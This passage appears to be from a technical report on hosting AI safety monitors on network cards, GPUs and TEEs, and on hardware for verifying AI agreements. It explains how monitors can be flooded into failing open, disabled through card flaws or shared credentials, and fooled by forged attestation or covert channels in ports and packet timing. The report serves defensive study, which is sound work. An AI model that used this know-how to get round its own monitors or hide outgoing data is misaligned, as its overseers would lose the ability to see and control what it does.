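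Collecting the packets can take far longer than classifying them. Lin, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis*, tested a somewhat larger neural network on a real BlueField-3. It reads the first 128 bytes of each of a flow's first five packets, with the addresses blanked out so that it cannot memorise them. The five packets took 70 milliseconds to arrive, and the card then took 2.3 milliseconds to classify the flow. Accuracy was measured by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and averages them over all categories, with 1 being perfect. The network scored 0.99 at recognising encrypted proxies, and 0.88 and 0.83 on two collections of network intrusions.

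On the same card, three larger classifiers built on transformers, the design behind most language models, took about 0.8 seconds per flow when five new flows arrived each second. At 500 new flows per second, a queue built up and the average delay rose to 30 seconds. Lin and colleagues also tried a classifier based on language models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, but it did not fit in the card's 32 gigabytes of memory.

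Even a fast classifier can produce too many alarms. On the first attack collection, O'Cuill and colleagues' network flagged 3% of harmless flows. At 2,000 new flows per second, a normal server load according to Lin and colleagues, that would be 60 false alarms every second if all the flows were long enough to classify. Altered traffic can also evade the classifiers. When Lin and colleagues randomised the 5% of bytes that mattered most to their network, its score on one intrusion collection fell by half. Retraining on altered traffic restored most of the loss.

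All these systems learned to recognise traffic such as malware, floods of requests and attempts to guess passwords. None of the tests used traffic from an AI agent, and an agent that posts a password on an ordinary website would probably produce none of the patterns the systems learned.

### Letting a GPU judge

A network card can also select traffic for a larger classifier on a GPU to evaluate. CodiLime's *An AI firewall where the CPU never touches a packet* describes a four-step proof of concept.

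1. A BlueField-2 card extracts the header from each web request.
2. The card writes the header into the GPU's memory by DMA.
3. A small transformer on the GPU checks the header for SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a request.
4. The card reads the verdict and either drops the packet or forwards it to the host.

The host's CPU sets up the shared memory at the start and is not involved after that. CodiLime, a software company, gives no figures for speed or accuracy. It suggests the same workflow could cover encrypted traffic, but the card would first need the keys to decrypt it.

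*Toward Intelligent Networks via AI-Aware GPU-Native Packet Processing* (Mirnajafizadeh, Hu and Jang, 2026) measures how quickly a GPU can classify traffic without the CPU's help. In its system, AGP, the network card does even less than the one in CodiLime's system. It is a plain ConnectX-6 that only delivers packets to the memory of an A100 GPU. A program running continuously on the GPU gathers statistics for each flow and passes them to a small neural network as soon as they are ready.

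The researchers compared AGP with two designs in which the CPU starts the neural network. One sends packets through the host's memory, and the other uses NVIDIA's software to deliver them straight to the GPU. At 60,000 new flows per second, the median time from the packet that triggered the classification to the final score was 19 microseconds for AGP, 438 for the host-memory design and 479 for the direct-to-GPU design. When the researchers saturated the link, the times were 19.5, 155 and 212 microseconds.

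The alternatives were slower at the lighter load because they judge flows in batches, and a batch takes longer to fill when fewer flows arrive. Batching uses the processor more efficiently but delays each decision. *Running Neural Networks on the NIC* (2020) reported that one CPU core could classify 1.2 million flows per second only with large batches, which raised the delay from tens of microseconds to tens of milliseconds.

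NVIDIA's software supports only cards newer than the ConnectX-6, so Mirnajafizadeh and colleagues had to replace part of it. Their comparison therefore does not show how the software performs on the hardware it is meant for. They also do not report detection accuracy, and their measurement ends when the GPU has a score. To block a flow, AGP's GPU signals the host's CPU, which then changes the policy. An intruder who controlled the host could presumably ignore that signal.

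A DPU could enforce the verdict instead. Lin and colleagues needed 0.35 milliseconds to install a new hardware rule on the BlueField-3. That is many times longer than AGP takes to reach a verdict, and an 800-gigabit link could carry another 35 megabytes before the rule took effect.

### Hold the action or let it proceed?

No guard model can judge every packet, but an agent performs far fewer actions than its server sends packets. In the build-failure example, the card could hold the first packet, usually less than 100 bytes, of the agent's connection to the web page while a guard model on a GPU judges the command that opened the connection. The card would need the host or the agent program to identify that command. If the judgement took 200 milliseconds, the connection would be delayed by that long.

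Over a task with 200 such actions, the delays would add up to 40 seconds, which is tolerable if the task takes an hour. If a person took five minutes to approve each action, the same task would take almost 17 hours longer. Operators can therefore hold many actions for review by a guard model but only a few for review by a person.

Letting an action proceed before the monitor has checked it makes sense when someone can undo the action. If an agent edits a file and the system keeps the old version, a monitor can raise an alarm a minute later and an administrator can restore the file. But nobody can take back a password after the agent has posted it, so the monitor has to check that action before it happens.

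The operator can also let a connection open but limit its speed until the verdict arrives. At one megabit per second, 25 kilobytes could leave in 200 milliseconds, which is a negligible part of a model's weights but more than enough to hold a password.

Chatbot replies involve the same choice. If the serving software holds each batch of tokens until the guard model has approved it, the user sees the text later. If it sends the tokens immediately and stops after an alarm, the user may already have read the beginning of a harmful answer.

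### When the monitor fails

A monitor can crash, lose its connection or take too long to answer. The operator has to decide beforehand whether actions then proceed (failing open) or stop (failing closed). An out-of-band monitor such as Argus fails open because actions don't wait for its verdict.

A network card may allow some connections and block others when its monitor fails. If the monitoring program on a BlueField's cores crashes while the switching hardware keeps working, the hardware would probably go on applying the rules it already has, so existing connections would continue. New connections would fail unless the operator had set a different default, because the first packet of each one goes to the crashed program. In CodiLime's system, the card depends on a verdict from the GPU, but the company does not explain what the card does if none arrives.

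An attacker can also make the monitor fail by overloading it. At 500 new flows per second, the transformer classifiers on Lin and colleagues' card finished only about 1,000 of 30,000 flows in a minute. If the card had allowed any connection it had not judged within a second, most of the traffic would have gone through unchecked. An intruder, or an agent that opens connections in a faulty loop, could therefore defeat a fail-open monitor without tampering with it. If the monitor failed closed, the same flood would block legitimate work. Limiting how many connections each program or tenant may open would help in both cases.

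Failing closed can frequently interrupt a large training run. Suppose 1,000 servers train one model, and each server's monitor crashes once in 1,000 days on average. The job will have about one monitor crash a day. If a crash blocks the back-end network, the whole job stops, because the GPUs can no longer exchange gradients.

Failing closed only where the damage could be irreversible would cause less disruption. If the monitor stops responding, the card could leave the back-end network running and restrict the front-end network to a short list of addresses, such as the job's storage servers. Training would continue, and an intruder could not use the failure to send the weights to an outside address. An agent that needs to visit new websites would have to stop until the monitor was working again.

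### What offloading costs

Moving a monitor off the CPU frees the host's cores, but the monitor still uses power and hardware elsewhere. Lin and colleagues' BlueField-3 drew 32 watts when idle and up to 64 watts while classifying traffic, out of a maximum of 150. That is small compared with the hundreds of watts a data-centre GPU can draw under load. According to NVIDIA's user guide, the BlueField-3 DPUs need an extra power cable, while the simpler SuperNIC versions can run on power from the slot.

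NVIDIA claims that going without a DPU would take four times as much power. ServeTheHome's report of the talk shows that the alternative to the DPU was a server in which every network card has its own CPU and memory. The claim therefore does not show whether a monitor uses less power on a DPU than on the host's existing CPU.

AGP added 20.5 watts to the server's power use, compared with 126 watts for the version that sent packets through the host's memory. Neither figure includes the 61.5 watts that the GPU draws when idle. An AI server already has GPUs, but a monitor running on them takes capacity from the model. AGP used about 2% of the A100's thread capacity, spread over as many as 32 of its 108 processing units, and 2.4 gigabytes of its memory. Mirnajafizadeh and colleagues did not measure how much AGP would slow a language model on the same GPU.

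NVIDIA includes a BlueField DPU in every Vera Rubin system, so the buyer pays for the card whether or not it runs a monitor. For servers without a DPU, the operator has to buy one for each, and a large data centre would need thousands.

The path between the host and the card adds delay. According to *Wave* (2024), the host takes about a microsecond to access the card's memory. If a monitor on the card had to approve every system call, a program that made 100,000 calls per second would spend at least a tenth of its time waiting, even if the monitor decided instantly. *Wave* also cites earlier systems that ran slower after offloading. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* found that the benefit of offloading depends on the workload and is greatest when the host has a lot of other work to do.

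The card's cores are also slower than the host's processors. Lin and colleagues' classifier took 2.3 milliseconds on the card, 0.74 on a server CPU and 0.018 on a data-centre GPU. If a server's CPU has spare cores, running the classifier there may well be faster. The main reason to use the card would then be to protect the monitor from the host.

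## Who can disable or alter the monitor?

A monitor can stop an action only while it is running and following the operator's rules. The table shows whether it would survive each of six adversaries, listed roughly in order of power.

| Adversary | Monitor on the CPU | Monitor on the GPU | Monitor on a DPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program without special privileges | Yes, if it runs under a different account | Yes, if it runs under a different account | Yes, unless the card has an unpatched flaw |
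| An intruder who controls the host | No, except inside a TEE | No, except inside a TEE | Yes, if the host cannot configure the card |
| An intruder on the management network | No | No | No, if the intruder can log in to the card |
| The operator | No, unless an outsider can verify a TEE | No, unless an outsider can verify a TEE | No, unless an outsider can verify the card |
| The hardware vendor | No | No | No |
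| Someone with physical access | No, even inside some TEEs | No, even inside some TEEs | No, because they can remove the card |

### Programs without privileges

An agent under an ordinary user account cannot unload an eBPF monitor, because that takes administrator rights. It also cannot stop a guard model that runs under another account. But it can kill a monitor that runs under its own account.

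Separate accounts help only if the software that separates them works. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw, which NVIDIA fixed in July 2025, could let a malicious container run code on the host with elevated privileges. An agent that escaped its container this way could disable any ordinary monitor on the host.

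People without an account can crash some monitors. DCGM Exporter is an NVIDIA program that runs on the host and publishes the GPU's counters over the network. Researchers at Lava found more than 2,000 servers where anyone on the internet could read these counters without a password, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). About a quarter of these servers also exposed debugging pages. An outsider could overload those pages until the exporter crashed, and the operator could then no longer see the GPUs' activity. The overload could also slow the AI workload. NVIDIA published a bulletin on 28 July 2026 and rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for security flaws.

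### What separates a DPU from its host

An intruder who controls the host can stop every ordinary program on it. A monitor on a DPU can keep running because the DPU has its own cores, memory and operating system. The intruder might still falsify the host memory that Argus reads, but the DPU would continue to apply its traffic rules.

This protection depends on how the operator has configured the card. A BlueField can work in three ways:

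- In NIC mode, it acts as a plain network card and normally runs no monitor.
- In DPU mode, the card's own operating system controls the traffic. An administrator on the host can still reach the card through the server's internal connections, for example to install a new operating system on it.
- In zero-trust mode, also called restricted-host mode, the card blocks that access. Administrators have to configure it from its own cores or through its management port.

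In ordinary DPU mode, an intruder with full control of the host may be able to remove the monitor by reinstalling the card's software or switching the card to NIC mode, even though the monitor runs on separate cores and memory.

Flaws can also weaken the restrictions. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2023) describes one that could let a restricted host gain higher privileges. *CVE-2025-23256* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a flaw in the card's management interface that could let someone with local access change the card's configuration without authorisation. Its severity score is 8.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) describes a third flaw, with a score of 6.7, that could let someone who already has high privileges run code through the management interface.

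### Signed firmware and attestation

Signed firmware makes it harder to put altered software on a card, and attestation lets another computer check what the card has loaded. In general, the two work together like this:

1. When the card starts, permanent code in its chip checks the vendor's signature on the first piece of firmware.
2. Each piece checks the next one before starting it.
3. The card records a hash of each piece.
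4. Another computer sends the card a random number. The card signs this number and the hashes with a key stored in its chip. The random number prevents the card from reusing an old answer.
5. The other computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with reference values for approved software.

A 2026 BlueField release lets operators retrieve the reference values automatically, according to NVIDIA.

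A valid signature means only that someone with the signing key approved the software. An old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, so the operator must block downgrades or reject the old hashes. An official image without a monitor would also pass the signature check. Vendors can also make signing mistakes. NVIDIA's *Bug Fixes in This Version* lists a key-storage security program that NVIDIA had signed with a development key, which it describes as not secure.

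Rejecting unsigned software can also cause problems. According to NVIDIA's *Bug Fixes in This Version*, an image that failed the check in one BlueField release halted the installation and locked the recovery path, so the update hung indefinitely. Someone with access to the update system might have been able to disrupt a card without running altered software on it.

Attestation normally covers what the card loaded at startup, so the hashes stay the same if an intruder later exploits a flaw in a running program. The hashes also need to cover the monitor's settings, because a card could have genuine firmware and a genuine copy of Argus but a manifest that approves the intruder's programs.

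### From a virtual machine to the card

In July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed three flaws that could let someone attack the card without first taking over the host. All three had a severity score of 9.0.

Two vulnerabilities involve virtual functions, which are virtual cards that a single network card presents to a server. The operator can give one to each virtual machine. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) each describe a flaw that could let a local user with access to a virtual function run code on the network card. Both flaws affect ConnectX cards as well as BlueField, so choosing a simpler card would not have avoided them.

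The other flaw is in BlueField-3 software that gives virtual machines a standard network connection. A user with few privileges in one virtual machine could exploit it to run code, according to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks*. NVIDIA found this flaw itself, and nobody had reported an attack that used it. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the updates to 28 July.

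A tenant in one virtual machine might therefore have been able to disable a monitor designed to keep working even if an intruder controlled the whole host. The published descriptions do not specify whether the attacker's code could reach a monitor on the Arm cores. Even if it could not, it might have interfered with the traffic rules from elsewhere on the card.

The updates help only after operators install them. When NVIDIA disclosed the flaws in September 2025, Heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reported no attacks. Dell's *DSA-2026-119* (2026), an advisory covering those flaws, first appeared nearly six months later, on 26 February 2026. Dell customers have to get driver updates for BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 cards from NVIDIA, because Dell does not supply them.

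### Protecting a monitor where it is

The operator can run the monitor in a trusted execution environment instead of moving it to a card. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine's memory from the host's operating system. NVIDIA's confidential computing extends this protection to the GPU.

If an operator runs the model, its serving software and a guard model in one virtual machine protected by a TEE, an intruder who controls the host can no longer replace a dangerous conversation with a harmless one on its way to the guard model. The intruder can still shut the virtual machine down, but this stops the main model too. To prevent someone from starting the same model without its guard, the owner can encrypt the weights and release the key only after attestation shows that the virtual machine has loaded the guard. The agent's tools should run elsewhere, because the TEE does not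 protect programs in the same virtual machine from each other.

In an early-access release, NVIDIA supported confidential containers only with AMD processors and only one GPU per container, which is not enough for a large model. But NVIDIA's validated configuration profile covers all of a server's GPUs.

Software flaws can break the protection too. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against altered data. Two attacks on TDX, Heckler and TDXdown, followed in 2024. In February 2025, Google reported a weakness in how AMD processors check signatures on microcode, the low-level code inside the processor. An attacker could use it to load malicious microcode. AMD released updates, but until an operator installed them, an intruder who controlled the host might have been able to defeat the TEE.

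### The management network

Zero-trust mode takes control of the card away from the host, but administrators can still configure it, usually over the management network. An intruder on that network with the right credentials may be able to reinstall the card's software, change its traffic rules or restart the server. With BlueField Astra, the intruder might be able to change the back-end network's rules as well.

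The tools on that network have had serious flaws. On 22 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, which automates the management of whole physical servers, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). The worst, with a score of 9.8, was a login credential built into the software, and another was an important function that required no authentication. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 2.0. An intruder who controlled such a tool might be able to replace the software on many servers, including any monitors on the hosts.

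A built-in credential is especially dangerous because someone who learns it from one installation can try it on all the others. Other NVIDIA products had similar problems:

- DGX OS, the operating system for NVIDIA's own servers, shipped with identical SSH host keys on multiple machines. SSH is the usual program for remote administration, and a server uses its host key to prove its identity. An attacker could have impersonated a server and intercepted an administrator's connection. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24218* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 8.1.
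- UFM Enterprise, which manages data-centre networks, contained a built-in encryption key that an attacker could use to extract information. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24166* (2026) rates its severity as medium.

An operator can create the same problem by using one administrator password for both the host and the card. An intruder who captures the password on the host can then log in to the card as an administrator. The card would accept the login even if its firmware were genuine and it were in the correct mode.

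The BlueField also has a baseboard management controller separate from the server's. In 2024, TZCERT, Tanzania's computer emergency response team, warned that a flaw in this controller on the BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 could let an attacker take control of the affected system.

Giving every card different credentials limits how far an intruder can spread. The operator can also send the monitor's reports to a computer that the card's administrators cannot change. That computer would raise an alarm if the reports stopped, although an intruder who controlled the card might be able to send false ones.

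### The operator and the vendor

An operator can disable its own monitor without exploiting a security flaw, because it holds the passwords. Attestation could help an outsider detect a change, but the outsider would need to check the attestation directly instead of relying on what the operator reports.

The hardware vendor could also interfere with the monitor, because it controls the keys that sign updates. NVIDIA makes the CPUs, GPUs and BlueField cards in a Vera Rubin server, so a malicious update signed by NVIDIA, or by someone who stole its keys, could affect a monitor on any of these chips. Attestation might not reveal the change, because NVIDIA also supplies the reference values. Running the monitor on a separate switch from another manufacturer would offer some protection, since NVIDIA could not update the switch.

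*TNIC* (2025) describes a trusted network card that moves the essential security functions into a small circuit that its designers formally verified, so less software has to be trusted. The design assumes that an attacker may control the host's CPU and try to reprogram the card after manufacture, but it still requires trust in the manufacturer, the supply chain and the card's physical package. The circuit is also much simpler than a safety monitor, and can help prove which machine sent a message but not whether the message is harmful.

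### Physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on TEEs. It uses a device that sits between a server's CPU and its memory and records the traffic. The equipment costs under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000.

The recorded data is encrypted, but deterministically, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. With those keys, they could run work on an NVIDIA GPU outside its TEE and still pass attestation.

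A server could then appear to run a model with its safety monitor when the monitor is absent, and an outsider relying on attestation would have no warning. The attacker needs physical access only while extracting the key, and could keep forging attestations until the vendor revoked it.

Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail. They worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also works on DDR5, which newer servers use. AMD had added ciphertext hiding to stop host software from reading encrypted memory, but it did not stop TEE.fail because its device reads the data directly from the wires.

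Neither Intel nor AMD planned to release mitigations, according to SC Media. Both companies consider physical attacks outside what these TEEs are meant to protect against. The updates that help against software attacks are unlikely to solve this problem. A complete fix would probably require processors that encrypt memory differently.

These attacks matter most when the operator is the adversary, because the operator controls who enters the data centre. They matter much less if the adversary is an intruder in another country, since TEE.fail, as SecurityWeek notes, requires access to the machine itself.

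Someone with physical access to a server can bypass a monitor on its network card by removing the card or connecting the server to the network through another one. The operator could configure its switches to accept only known cards, which would prevent a casual replacement, but someone with access to the switches could reverse that setting. Tamper-evident enclosures could at least make physical changes easier to discover.

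### One card with many powers

Putting several security functions on one DPU gives the operator fewer systems to protect. The card has fewer users than the host and does not have to run the tenant's programs. The operator can restrict who logs in and install the same tested software on every card.

A BlueField card could read the host's memory with Argus, control its files with Vault and set its traffic rules with DOCA Flow. With Astra, it would also control the back-end network. An intruder who took over the card could silence the alerts and open a route for stolen data, and might also be able to read prompts and passwords in the host's memory.

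The IOMMU can normally limit how much host memory a compromised card can reach, but Argus needs settings that relax this limit. Installing the monitor can therefore make a compromised card more dangerous to the host, though the memory of confidential virtual machines would stay protected.

Programs on the card also need protection from each other. Kfoury and colleagues describe isolation between functions on commodity SmartNICs as poor, and researchers have demonstrated attacks on it. If the operator runs Argus on the same card as another company's firewall, a flaw in the firewall might expose the host data that Argus has collected.

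Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues (2024), in *SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC*, propose hardware that isolates the functions on a network card from each other. Each function gets its own memory and a reserved share of the card's internal connections, so other functions can neither read its data nor slow it down. S-NIC also protects functions from the data-centre provider. Kfoury and colleagues describe the performance loss as modest. S-NIC is a research hardware design, so an operator cannot add it to an existing BlueField with a software update.

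The operator could instead divide the work, for example by running Argus on the card and putting the firewall in a switch. An intruder would then have to defeat both to send data out unnoticed. This setup costs more to maintain, and it helps less if the devices share an administrator password or a software vulnerability.

NVIDIA's claim that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass BlueField-enforced infrastructure security policies" is false if taken literally. NVIDIA reasons that the BlueField card is separate from the system it protects, but the company has disclosed flaws that could let attackers run code on the card or change its configuration. Attackers can also avoid the card if they use only NVLink or a local disk.

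If the card runs current software in zero-trust mode and has its own credentials, an intruder who controls only the host should find it hard to change the card's rules. Rasifard and colleagues make a similar claim for SADRA, but explicitly limit it to an untrusted host. NVIDIA's announcement does not limit its claim this way or cite an independent test of the card's defences.

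## What if the machine's owner is the party being checked?

Zero-trust mode protects the network card from an intruder on the host, but not from the card's owner, who may be the party being checked. Suppose two rival countries agree to limit the training of AI models, and each wants proof that the other's data centres comply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* frames the problem as the United States and China checking each other, and assumes that well-funded state agencies will try to cheat.

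The verifier (the party that wants proof) has to assume that the owner may have altered any chip, program or log in the data centre. The owner, in turn, has to assume that a device from the verifier may steal model weights or sabotage the hardware. Both parties therefore need to be able to trust the monitor, even though neither trusts the other's chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into four parts: confirming that the owner ran the workloads it declared, that those workloads obey the rules, that the known data centres ran nothing else, and that there are no secret data centres. Monitors in the known data centres help mainly with the first three. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so a method can miss a small amount of computing and still be useful.

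### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

One proposal is to put a small, jointly approved computer beside the AI chips and seal both in a secure enclosure that protects them from physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne (2025) call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, in *Part II* of a series on the idea. The small computer, called a guarantee processor, collects data about the workload, checks it against agreed rules and signs a certificate with the result. Because the check happens inside the enclosure, the owner can share the certificate without revealing its code, data or weights.

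The guarantee processor can be far simpler than the chip it monitors. Its designers could publish the whole design, and either side could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. A server could also hold three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, so that one compromised chip could not decide the result. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, enough to repeat the work of one of the GPU's 192 processing units.

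The rules will change over time, so the processor needs updates that no single party can impose. It could accept an update only if, say, three of five governments had signed it. An owner might still refuse to install stricter rules, so the AI chip could require a new licence every few months. Each licence could specify the oldest version of the rules it allows. Whoever issued the licences could then shut down a country's AI chips by withholding new ones. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties should have to approve any such enforcement.

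The enclosure's required strength depends on what the owner is claiming. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a claim about past workloads, because an inspector can find the broken seal. A promise about future workloads needs a stronger one, because an owner who no longer cared about being caught could open the enclosure and use the chip without following the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a mesh of conductors in the enclosure's wall. If someone cut the mesh, its electrical resistance would change, and charged capacitors would destroy the chip.

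Sealing an AI chip is difficult because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure. A larger enclosure around a rack or a whole data centre would be quicker to build but more likely to contain a part that needs repair, and one breach would expose every chip inside. Enclosures for small cryptographic processors already exist. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. They still expect that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

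### Where could the guarantee processor go?

Several parts of a server already contain a processor that could do this work. The table gives Petrie and Aarne's main considerations for each.

| Location | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | NVIDIA GPUs reportedly have 10 to 40 small cores, some with full access to the chip | The design is secret, so outsiders cannot easily audit it, and changes need the manufacturer's help |
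| Network card | Handles traffic between servers, can read GPU memory by DMA, and is replaceable | Has to keep up with the network, and large cloud companies have their own systems for it |
| Management controller | Easy to replace in some newer racks, and has access to power readings | Is not on the data path, so the owner could more easily give it false readings |
| CPU | Needs only new software, so it is the quickest to deploy | Depends on a TEE, and the owner could run a workload without the checking software |

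A dedicated guarantee processor built into future AI chips would be the most secure option but also the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding one to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. By these figures, the new chips would replace the old ones 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. A component that fits into existing servers could be ready sooner.

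### An interlock on the network card

A processor that only takes measurements from outside the data path can receive false ones. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component on the only path for data and instructions into the sealed enclosure. The AI chip cannot work without passing data through the interlock, and the verifier does not have to trust or understand the chip's internal design.

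The interlock can also control which chips work together:

1. The owner declares which chips will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its approved partners, or requests them from an outside authority that can refuse.
3. It creates a secret key for its outgoing data and sends that key, in encrypted form, to those partners only.
4. The interlock encrypts everything that leaves the enclosure, so any other chip receives unreadable data.

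An agreement could use this to limit a training run to a fixed number of chips.

The closer the interlock is to the AI chip, the faster it has to be. An NVIDIA H100 GPU exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory and 900 over NVLink, but only 128 over the connection to the network card. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11% of the GPU's computing power, compared with 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for the network card connection. Many network cards already have encryption hardware and programmable processors. Amazon installs its own network cards in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, so a third party could plausibly supply one. For these reasons, Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for outsiders to modify.

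A network card works as an interlock only if nothing can bypass it. In an ordinary server, the CPU's instructions to the GPUs and all NVLink traffic bypass the card, so the enclosure would have to contain the CPUs and every GPU that shares an NVLink connection. In an NVL72, that means the whole rack. The card could then control what entered and left the rack, but it would still have to read GPU memory by DMA to check the work inside. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify these readings, and that NVIDIA's confidential computing currently blocks other companies' devices from reading GPU memory this way.

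### Counting the operations in a training run

Some agreements might limit the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. An owner could try to evade the limit by claiming that 80% of its GPUs were serving users when in fact all of them were training one model. Petrie and Aarne describe how interlocks could detect this.

Each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate operation count for each AI chip. When chip A sends data to chip B, A's log is sent with it. B's processor adds any chips missing from its own log and, for chips in both logs, keeps the higher count. The counts in B's log then add up to the number of operations that could have contributed to B's data.

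A single running total would count some work twice. If chip A performed 2,000 operations and chip B added 1,000, B would return its result to A with a total of 3,000. A would then add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. If the log keeps a separate entry for each chip, the sum stays at 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips exchange.

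An owner might also save a half-trained model and later load it as if it were ordinary data. To discourage this, the interlock could accept large inputs only if an auditor had recorded their hashes three months before. If the limit were 10^26 operations, reaching 10^27 through a series of shorter runs would take an owner more than two years.

The guarantee processor needs more than a count to check rules about the kind of computation, such as a ban on reinforcement learning. The owner's software could declare each operation as it happens, and the processor could repeat a random sample and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most valuable research project in their plan, but when they wrote, nobody had developed the language needed for the declarations.

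Their estimates for the enclosure, the processor, the declarations and the automatic checks total roughly 40 to 90 person-years of work, and they suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million. If the parts fit easily into existing servers, they expect deployment within two to four years. Otherwise, it would have to wait for new AI chips. They wrote this in April 2025 and wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, so even the favourable case would barely meet their target. The prototype they mention measures power from outside the chip and is not an interlock.

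### Tapping the network

A network tap copies traffic without controlling it, so it is less disruptive than an interlock. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, including network taps, on-chip security features, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies.

The taps would record random samples of the data that chips exchange. The verifier would check whether the samples fit the workloads the owner declared. The analysis could run on a "trusted cluster", where the verifier supplies and guards the computers and the owner controls what information leaves the building.

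Tapping individual AI chips would reveal the most, but it would mean modifying the memory inside the chip's package or NVIDIA's proprietary NVLink. Taps between servers are easier because the connections carry around 100 gigabytes per second instead of thousands, follow more open standards and use replaceable parts. But these taps miss everything that stays inside a server, including the instructions the CPU sends to the GPUs. Baker and colleagues think they may be more useful as a supplement to rerunning parts of a workload than as proof on their own.

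Even a server-level tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds if it kept everything, so it has to take samples or process the data immediately. The owner must also leave the traffic unencrypted or provide the keys on computers it supervises. The hardest problem is that the verifier has to show from samples of a cluster's traffic that the cluster ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues describe as unsolved.

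A network device could also restrict what the owner can do, so that the verifier has less to analyse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing the GPUs into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. If each GPU produced 2,000 tokens per second and sent 200 bytes per token, a group of 128 would need about 410 megabits per second to serve its users. At that speed, sending the gradients of a model with 100 billion parameters once, at two bytes each, would take more than an hour, so ordinary training across many groups would be impractically slow. The speed limit would not stop training within one group, and it would be less effective against training methods that exchange less data.

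### The Secure Gateway Device

The verifier could instead monitor only the connections between the data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a Secure Gateway Device for this purpose. The device is meant to keep the owner from getting the results of a secret workload out unnoticed, though it could not directly detect or prevent the workload itself.

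The device would preferably be placed where the gateway has already decrypted users' TLS traffic. It would work as follows.

1. The owner and the verifier each commit to a secret random number, reveal it and combine the two. Neither side can choose the combined number.
2. A processor called an active warden uses these numbers to overwrite header fields that a sender could choose freely. Without this step, the choice of port number alone could carry about 15 secret bits per connection. The warden keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program.
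3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
4. Another processor computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The owner keeps the contents.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes to challenge. The owner sends the matching prompts and replies to a secure facility, which reruns the model and checks that the result produces the same hash.

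In this design, the two sides don't have to trust the same chip. Optical splitters, passive parts with no processor, copy the light in one fibre into a second. The owner can use one splitter to confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can use another to confirm that the warden inserted the agreed random numbers.

A hash of a very short message could still reveal the message. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess up to about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They therefore recommend at least ten tokens per message, or a hash that covers many packets at once.

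### How much would the verifier have to check?

The verifier needs to challenge only a sample of the hashes. If a fraction p of the records is false, k independent challenges all pick true records with probability (1 − p)^k, so the verifier finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, this is about 96%, regardless of the total amount of traffic.

This figure holds only if the facility recognises every false record it checks, and it depends heavily on how much the owner falsifies. If only one record in 100,000 were false, 3,200 challenges would have a 3% chance of finding one, and the verifier would need about 320,000 challenges to reach 96%. A small share of false records can also hide a large amount of computing, because a calculation that occupied thousands of GPUs might have a very short result.

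The device would add little delay. Cankaya and colleagues expect the warden to hold packets for 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a model takes about 30 milliseconds to produce a token. Users would see the whole reply slightly later, but the tokens would arrive at the same average rate. The two sides would generate the random numbers in advance, so this would not slow the traffic.

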